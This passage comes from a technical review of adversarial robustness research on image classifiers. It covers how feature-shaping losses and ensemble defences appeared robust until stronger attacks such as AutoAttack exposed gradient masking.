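Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, ran this test on a ResNet-152 fine-tuned for CIFAR-10. They trained a separate linear classifier on the features of each layer. Attacks at 8/255 on the network's final prediction had little effect on the accuracy of these classifiers, except in the very last layers. When an attack instead targeted the classifier at any one layer, that classifier's accuracy fell to zero, so early layers are just as vulnerable as late ones, but to different perturbations. Perturbations made for an early layer hardly affected the middle and late layers,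 and those made for a middle layer left the early and late layers largely intact.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to use this difference as a defence, since an attacker would have to fool many layers at once. Their network receives each image at four resolutions with added noise and combines the predictions of several layers with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any single layer or class. Without adversarial training, their best ensemble reached about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack.

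The protection did not survive an attack adapted to it. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that CrossMax and the random noise mask the gradients. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed perturbations for this easier network, and then applied them to the original one. They also averaged the gradient over many random versions of the input. On 100 test images at 8/255, each addition to the attack lowered the accuracy:

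| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + perturbations from the averaged network | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These figures come from a corrected version of the study. Fort discovered that a programming error in the original had allowed perturbations ten times the permitted size. The corrected attack still removed most of the claimed robustness, so an attacker can fool the layers together as well as separately. The 40% that Su and colleagues measured probably reflects how narrowly their perturbations were aimed.

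### Robustness that appears late in training

If collapse doesn't protect a network, something else must explain the late gains in robustness that Papyan and colleagues measured. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) also found what they call delayed robustness, in which networks become harder to fool long after they have fitted the training data. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to resist PGD after about 10,000 training steps, and by 200,000 steps its accuracy under PGD was almost as high as on clean images.

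Their explanation concerns the shape of h. A ReLU network divides the space of images into regions and is linear within each one. Some neuron switches on or off at each border between regions. Humayun and colleagues surrounded each image with a small set of test points and counted the neurons that were on at some of the points and off at others. This count rose while the network was fitting the data and fell later, as the borders moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary. With fewer borders nearby, the network is closer to linear around each image.

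PGD alone is weak evidence for robustness here because Humayun and colleagues mostly trained without weight decay, so the logit margins could grow until they masked the gradients. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, therefore repeated the experiments with AutoAttack, though with only ten steps for each gradient-based attack. Robustness still rose late in training. But in their tests on photographs, with a ResNet-18 and two vision transformers, they limited perturbations to 0.0025, which is less than one step on the 255-step pixel scale and about a twelfth of the usual 8/255. Their results confirm delayed robustness to very small perturbations but do not show whether it occurs at 8/255.

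This process is also unlikely to explain the gains in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues. Batch normalisation prevented or greatly postponed delayed robustness, and strong weight decay postponed it in an MNIST network. Papyan and colleagues used both in their networks. Humayun and colleagues leave open whether the two processes are connected, but Fahradyan and colleagues found a hint that they are. In an MNIST network, the positions of the largest entries in the feature vector were the same for images of the same class but differed between classes.

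Fahradyan and colleagues attribute the late gains to these few very large entries, called massive activations. A large entry can move the input of a layer far from the points where its neurons switch, so a small perturbation no longer changes which neurons are active. They prove this for a simplified network, on the assumption that one entry dominates at every layer and that every neuron gives it enough weight. To test the idea in trained networks, they set the largest entries to zero and counted the predictions that an attack left unchanged, whether right or wrong. ViT Tiny is a small vision transformer, GPT here is a small language model trained on Shakespeare, and Pythia is a family of openly available language models:

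| Network | Entries set to zero | Accuracy | Predictions unchanged under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | none | 71.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT Tiny | 4 largest | 59.4% | 21.9% |
| ViT Tiny | 4 random | 71.7% | 38.8% |
| GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% |
| Pythia 160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% |
| Pythia 160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% |

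Removing the largest entries made predictions much less stable, but it also damaged clean accuracy, so the instability may only show that the networks had stopped working properly. Earlier research on language models, which Fahradyan and colleagues cite, found that massive activations act as nearly constant biases. Setting them to zero ruined performance, but replacing them with their average value made almost no difference. Removing random entries is a weak control because deleting a few small numbers disturbs a network far less than deleting its largest ones.

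The largest language model measured was Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Massive activations and resistance to attack increased together during its training, earlier than in the image networks. The attack changed the vectors that represent the input tokens, which a user who can only type text cannot do directly. Fahradyan and colleagues limited the perturbation to only 0.001 for the 160-million-parameter version, and the attack still changed more than 93% of that model's predictions.

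## Losses designed to change the geometry, and how they fared under strong attack

Ordinary training can pack the training features of each class tightly together and still let a small perturbation move them to another class. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups tried to prevent this by changing the loss, hoping that denser or more widely separated classes would be harder to confuse. Their first tests were encouraging, but stronger attacks then reduced the accuracy of two of the networks trained this way to 0.3% or less. Only losses combined with adversarial training kept substantial robust accuracy.

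### How each loss moves the features

The center loss makes the smallest change. It keeps softmax cross-entropy, L_CE, and adds a second term:

L = L_CE + (λ/2) ‖z − c_y‖²

Here c_y is a centre for the correct class, and λ sets the weight of the new term. Cross-entropy keeps the classes apart, while the new term pulls each feature vector towards its class's centre, even after the network classifies the example confidently. If a batch contains n images of a class, that class's centre moves towards their mean by a fraction αn/(1 + n) of the distance, where α is a learning rate. With α = 0.5 and nine images, it moves 45% of the way. Pang and colleagues object that the two terms compete, so training has to trade compactness against separation.

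L-GM, the Gaussian-mixture loss of Wan and colleagues, computes the logits from distances to the class means and subtracts a margin m from the correct logit during training. If all classes have unit variance, an example counts as correctly classified in the loss only if ‖z − c_y‖² + m is less than the squared distance from z to every other class mean.

A simplex-target loss fixes the class positions before training. Pang, Du and Zhu did this in 2018 with a loss called MMLDA, which puts the class means at the corners of a simplex but keeps softmax. Because all corners μ_k have the same length, the squared terms cancel, and the loss becomes

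L = −log[exp(z · μ_y) / sum over k of exp(z · μ_k)]

MMLDA is softmax cross-entropy with fixed output weights and no biases. It sets the class directions but still rewards longer features without limit. The MMC loss uses the same kind of centres but drops softmax from training, so each feature vector has a definite target. Comparing the two therefore comes close to isolating the effect of softmax.

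Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks*, applied a separation loss at several depths of the network. They blame adversarial examples mainly on classes being too close together in feature space. For each example, their loss is

L_PC = ‖z − c_y‖ − [1/(C − 1)] × sum over j ≠ y of (‖z − c_j‖ + ‖c_y − c_j‖)

The loss pulls z towards the centre of its class, pushes it away from the other centres, and pushes the centres apart. Training learns the centres along with the network. In a ResNet-110, the loss acts on the features after two intermediate stages and on a later layer with 1,024 features. The researchers trained the network with cross-entropy alone for 200 epochs and with both losses for another 300.

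For fixed centres that don't all lie on one line, the triangle inequality implies that L_PC is lowest at z = c_y, so the loss does compact the classes. *Deeply Supervised Discriminative Learning for Adversarial Defense*, an extended version of the paper, by Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, squares all the distances. The terms in ‖z‖² then cancel, and the gradient with respect to z becomes 2(c̄ − c_y), where c̄ is the average of the other classes' centres. This gradient doesn't depend on z, so the squared loss gives every feature vector in a class the same push, which moves the class away from the others without making it more compact.

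Neither version has a minimum once the centres can move. If every feature vector equals its centre, doubling all features and centres lowers the loss, so other parts of training, such as weight decay, have to limit the scale. As with the simplex, scaling up the features increases the distance between classes but not the input margin.

To support their design, Mustafa and colleagues show that if a permitted perturbation moves a feature vector by at most r, and clean features of different classes are always more than 2r apart, then perturbed images of two classes can never have the same features. But r depends on how sharply h changes with its input. Their loss measures only distances between clean features and centres, so reducing it can increase both the separation and r.

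### The first results

Pang and colleagues compared five losses on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-32 and perturbations of up to 8/255. They ran 50 steps of PGD with several random restarts. In the targeted version, the attack aims for a chosen wrong class, and in the untargeted version any error will do. The table gives the share of test images that the network still classified correctly:

| Loss | Clean | Targeted PGD | Untargeted PGD |
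|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9% | 1% or less | 3.6% |
| Cross-entropy with center loss | 92.8% | 1% or less | 4.3% |
| MMLDA (fixed simplex with softmax) | 92.4% | 1% or less | 9.7% |
| L-GM | 92.5% | 8.9% | 4.9% |
| MMC with random centres | 92.3% | 20.9% | 18.4% |
| MMC | 92.7% | 26.6% | 24.8% |

The MMC loss appeared to raise robust accuracy from under 4% to about 25% with almost no drop in clean accuracy and almost no extra computation. A deeper network, ResNet-110, reached 31.4% under the untargeted attack when trained with the MMC loss, compared with 2.9% when trained with cross-entropy. The researchers concluded that extra network capacity could improve robustness with the MMC loss but not with cross-entropy.

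Pang and colleagues used random centres on the sphere of radius 10 to separate the effect of density from that of optimal placement. This version already gave 18.4%, so they attributed most of the gain to density and the rest to the simplex.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular, so random centres are typically about 90° apart, compared with 96.4° in the simplex. Both versions therefore have dense, widely separated classes. Both also have the large gaps between logits later found to interfere with attacks, so the experiment can't distinguish real robustness from a failing attack.

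Mustafa and colleagues reported similar gains for ResNet-110. Under ten steps of PGD with a limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.01% with softmax to 27.2% with their loss. It reached 46.7% when they added adversarial training. They also tried other losses at several depths of the network:

| Loss at several depths | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
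| Center loss | 86.3% | 6.9% |
| Contrastive loss | 86.9% | 24.5% |
| Triplet loss | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| L_PC | 90.5% | 27.2% |

The contrastive loss pulls together pairs of images from the same class and pushes pairs from different classes apart until they are a preset distance from each other. The triplet loss requires each image to be closer to an image of its own class than to one of another class. The researchers concluded from these results that distance-based losses suit robust learning better than cross-entropy does.

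### The re-tests

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the MMC loss to represent defences that replace cross-entropy and expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defence.

The logits are the negative squared distances to the centres. The largest was typically near 0 and the rest near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under a standard attack from 24% to 18%. This was a warning sign, because rescaling the logits doesn't change any predictions.

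They then attacked the features directly. For each wrong class j, they searched for a permitted perturbation that minimises

‖h(x + δ) − μ_j‖²

The attack's objective is the MMC loss with a wrong label, up to a factor of two. Its gradient grows with the distance to the target centre, which helps the attacker for the same reason that it helps training. An attack on an image succeeds if it works for any of the nine wrong classes. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031.

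In the same year, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 networks. The next table lists four of them, with the accuracy that remained after each component of AutoAttack alone and after all of them together, with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Network | Clean | PGD on cross-entropy | PGD on logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack | First reported |
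|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC, ResNet-110 | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, ResNet-110 | 89.16% | 8.16% | 1.13% | 0.71% | 33.91% | 0.28% | 32.32% |
| MMC with adversarial training, ResNet-32 | 80.89% | 57.07% | 43.50% | 44.06% | 49.73% | 43.48% | 55.0% |
| Standard adversarial training, WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |

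According to the appendix, the MMC network without adversarial training is the ResNet-110, so the relevant original figure is 31.4%, not the smaller network's 24.8%. The extra depth seemed to make the MMC loss more effective, but the deeper network had no robustness under AutoAttack.

These results are conclusive for the tested networks, because an adversarial example is valid however the attacker found it. They don't prove that every network with dense features is equally fragile. Still, the MMC loss implemented the density argument most directly, and the network that had seemed most robust misclassified an attacked version of every test image.

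Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence that fixes the targets of the outputs instead of the features. It gives each class a binary codeword, trains a separate classifier for each bit, and predicts the class with the nearest codeword. Its designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 0.031, which the new attack reduced to under 5%. They also reported nearly 40% at a limit of 0.5, but no defence can exceed about 10% at that limit on a balanced ten-class test set, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

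### How large logits hide adversarial examples

The MMC loss creates extreme logits by design. Two simplex centres of length 10 have a squared distance of 2 × 100 × (1 + 1/9) = 222. A feature vector at its own class's centre therefore has a logit of 0 for the correct class and −222 for every other class, close to the values that Tramèr and colleagues observed.

Softmax turns a gap of 222 into a probability of about 10^−96 for each wrong class. The smallest positive number in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds these probabilities to zero and the correct probability to one. The cross-entropy gradient is then exactly zero, so PGD does not move the image. This explains why the MMC network kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD on cross-entropy, while two other attacks reduced its accuracy to zero.

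This is the same gradient masking that made networks look robust after label smoothing and high-temperature training.

Croce and Hein demonstrate the effect on another CIFAR-10 network with large logits. When they ran PGD on the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and gave a much lower robust accuracy. Since the best constant varies between networks, they designed an attack objective that doesn't depend on the scale. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

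DLR = −(s_y − largest wrong logit) / (largest logit − third largest logit)

Adding a constant to all logits or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the ratio unchanged. In the three-class example with logits 2, 1 and −2, DLR is −(2 − 1)/(2 + 2) = −0.25 if class 1 is correct. Multiplying the logits by 200 reduces the cross-entropy loss from 0.327 to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, but DLR is still −0.25. DLR is positive only when the network misclassifies the input. AutoAttack uses a targeted version of DLR and tries the nine most likely wrong classes as targets for each image.

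### Why the adaptive tests failed too

Gradient masking doesn't fully explain the original MMC results, because Pang and colleagues did not attack their networks through cross-entropy. They knew that standard attacks could fail, and they report their MMC results under adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence. Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence came with no adaptive analysis and that its evaluation relied on cross-entropy, but the paper by Pang and colleagues has a section on adaptive attacks and an appendix with the objectives those attacks used.

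The objectives explain much of the failure. In the untargeted PGD test, the attack maximises the distance between the feature vector and its own centre:

‖z − μ_y‖²

An attack can increase a feature vector's distance from its class centre μ_y without moving it closer to a decision boundary. If the vector starts slightly beyond μ_y, as seen from the origin, the gradient pushes it further outwards. The prediction doesn't change, because μ_y remains the nearest centre however far the vector moves in that direction.

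A better objective compares two distances:

½‖z − μ_j‖² − ½‖z − μ_y‖²

where j is the strongest wrong class. With centres of equal length, this equals z · (μ_y − μ_j), and it becomes negative exactly when z is closer to the wrong centre. The appendix by Pang and colleagues lists this objective and even recommends it for causing misclassification. But they used it only in the Carlini and Wagner attack, and not in the PGD tests behind their headline figures.

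A result from Croce and Hein suggests that this choice mattered a great deal. The numerator of DLR also compares the correct class with the highest-scoring wrong class. An untargeted attack on DLR, with 100 steps and five restarts, reduced the MMC network's accuracy to 0.49%, so trying every wrong class in turn was unnecessary.

The targeted attack of Pang and colleagues minimised the distance to the centre of a wrong class, a sound objective that Tramèr and colleagues later used too. It still left 26.6% of images correctly classified. Pang and colleagues describe the attack with a single target label, and an image that is hard to move towards "truck" may be easy to move towards "cat". This probably explains much of the difference between the two attacks' results, although they may also have used different numbers of steps and restarts.

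Several of the original results already hinted at a problem:

- Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted attack, so a well-functioning untargeted attack should leave at most as many correct predictions. At a limit of 16/255, the MMC network kept 17.5% accuracy under the untargeted attack but only 13.4% under the targeted one.
- The Carlini and Wagner attack, with the better objective, fooled the MMC network with an average perturbation length of 0.17. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, this is about 0.003 per value, less than one of the eight permitted steps. Adversarially trained networks needed an average of at least 0.63.
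- SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples, became stronger as its samples grew. With 128, 4,096 and 8,192 samples per step, the MMC network's accuracy was 57%, 41% and 37%.

Pang and colleagues took the SPSA results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy under SPSA was approaching accuracy under PGD. But both attacks maximised the same unsuitable objective, the distance from the correct centre, so agreement between them would show only that they maximised it equally well.

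The separation loss of Mustafa and colleagues seems to have looked robust because the original attacks were too weak. Mustafa and colleagues ran PGD for only ten steps, each a quarter of the perturbation limit. Their adaptive attack on the sum of cross-entropy and L_PC was just as short, and it lowered accuracy only from 27.2% to 27.1%. A later PGD attack on cross-entropy reduced the tested network's accuracy to 8.16%, so its gradients were still largely usable.

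Croce and Hein run PGD for 100 steps and adjust the step size automatically. It starts at twice the perturbation limit so that the attack can explore the permitted region. At preset checkpoints, the attack halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the objective, or if the best value has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best image found so far and uses the smaller steps to refine it.

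Papers on other defenses also often overestimated robustness. Among 49 networks without random components, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. None of AutoAttack's component attacks was reliable alone. PGD on cross-entropy gave accuracies up to 89 points higher than the best component attack, Square Attack up to 70 and FAB up to 59. The largest gap for PGD on DLR was less than 12 points.

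Even AutoAttack's combination of attacks can miss adversarial examples. It left 18.50% accuracy on a network with a discontinuous activation function, but RobustBench lists 7.40% after extra restarts. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that researchers can't fully automate adaptive attacks and have to study each defence separately. When a defence changes the training loss, they recommend also examining the loss used in the attack.

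This advice applies to newer proposals that rearrange the features, such as *CCAR* and *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*. For a loss with class centres, a convincing evaluation would include AutoAttack and an attack that directly reduces the distance to each wrong centre.

### Compact features after training

A more recent method, MeanSparse, makes features more compact without changing the loss. It suppresses small deviations of features from their mean in an adversarially trained network. The idea is that these deviations contribute little to clean accuracy, but attackers can exploit them.

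RobustBench lists two such networks together with the networks they were built from:

| Original network | Original network's robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seemed to add one or two percentage points of robust accuracy. The adapted attack computed the gradient using a smooth substitute for the new component, a technique that Tramèr and colleagues describe for components that are hard to differentiate. Against this attack, both MeanSparse networks scored below the networks they were built from. Here too, the apparent gain depended on an attack that couldn't follow the gradient through the defence.

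### New losses combined with adversarial training

There is a good reason to combine the MMC loss with adversarial training. If a network trains on both an image and its perturbed version, the loss pulls both feature vectors towards the same centre. Pang and colleagues point out that the sum of the two squared distances limits how far apart the features can be:

‖h(x) − μ_y‖² + ‖h(x + δ) − μ_y‖² ≥ ½‖h(x) − h(x + δ)‖²

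Reducing the left side therefore also limits how far the attack moves the features, which training on clean images does not do.

"Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness", which introduced the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, reported a small benefit. After adversarial training with untargeted PGD, a ResNet-32 had 55.0% accuracy with the MMC loss and 53.9% with cross-entropy under a 50-step attack. AutoAttack reduced the MMC network's accuracy to 43.48%, slightly below the 44.04% that standard adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues achieved in the same evaluation.

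These two figures don't show which loss is better, because WideResNet-34-10 is much larger than ResNet-32, and Mądry and colleagues found that adversarial training benefits from larger networks. Among the smaller networks that Croce and Hein tested, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 43.21% accuracy and a ResNet-20 kept 34.95%, so 43.48% is a respectable result for a ResNet-32. A fair test would run AutoAttack on a ResNet-32 adversarially trained with cross-entropy.

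The results show that masking persisted. PGD on cross-entropy left the MMC network with 57.07% accuracy, while PGD on DLR left it with 43.50%. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, the two attacks differed by less than half a point. The MMC network's accuracy fell 11.5 points below its original evaluation, and the Mądry network's fell 3.0. If the ResNet-32 trained with cross-entropy had also lost only 3 points, it would have clearly beaten the MMC version.

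Pang and colleagues' results for another MMC network, adversarially trained against targeted PGD, were even more suspicious. When they doubled the limit of the untargeted test attack to 16/255, the network's accuracy fell only from 53.5% to 45.1%, while the corresponding cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 47.8% to 16.0%.

Masked gradients can also weaken training, because the network learns to resist only the perturbations the training attack finds. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

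RobustBench contains two closer comparisons of methods that shape the features during adversarial training:

| Method | Architecture | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Metric learning | WideResNet-34-10 | 86.21% | 47.41% |
| Adversarial training designed to limit overfitting | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.34% | 53.42% |
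| Hypersphere embedding | WideResNet-34-20 | 85.14% | 53.74% |
| Adversarial training with tuned settings | WideResNet-34-20 | 86.43% | 54.39% |

Metric learning pulls features of the same class together and pushes features of different classes apart, as the triplet loss does. It scored 3.4 points higher than standard adversarial training with the same architecture. Hypersphere embedding fixes the lengths of the features and output weights, as the angular-margin losses do. It scored within a point of two methods that don't fix these lengths.

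Differences of a few points are hard to attribute to the loss. An ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-50 from a public library reaches 49.25%, more than the metric-learning network, so details of training and architecture can have effects at least as large. These entries do show that networks trained with feature-shaping losses can achieve real robustness when they also train on adversarial examples. The record is much worse without such training. ClusTR, another method based on clustering the features, is listed at 0.00%.

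### What the most robust networks use

Wu and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 74.97% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 73.71% for the top entry on RobustBench. Both networks used adversarial training with large amounts of synthetic data. The larger MeanSparse network scored slightly higher than both under AutoAttack, but lower than both under the adapted attack. The leaderboard lists architectures and extra data but not training losses, so it doesn't show which loss the top entry used.

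It does allow a rough comparison between the effect of a new loss and the effect of scale. Two of its entries use a WideResNet-28-10 and 20 million synthetic images. The entry from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* scores 67.31%, and the one from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* scores 67.73%, a difference of 0.42 percentage points. The second paper's loss modifies the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which TRADES uses to compare predictions on clean and perturbed images, so it does not prescribe positions for the classes in feature space.

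Increasing the scale had a much larger effect. With 50 million synthetic images and a WideResNet-70-16, the method from the diffusion paper reached 70.69%, a gain of 3.4 points. The top entry uses 300 million synthetic images and an even deeper network. Schmidt and colleagues had argued that robust learning needs more data, and adding data is the approach that has worked. Pang and colleagues had hoped to avoid the need for more data by packing the features of existing images more densely.

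Robust accuracy is lower on harder datasets. Bunzel calculates that 38 robust networks on CIFAR-100 average 32.12% under attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255, and 66.61% on clean images. On ImageNet, 30 networks average 46.69% at a limit of only 4/255, half the CIFAR-100 limit, and 73.12% on clean images. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench average 93.65% on clean images, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network.
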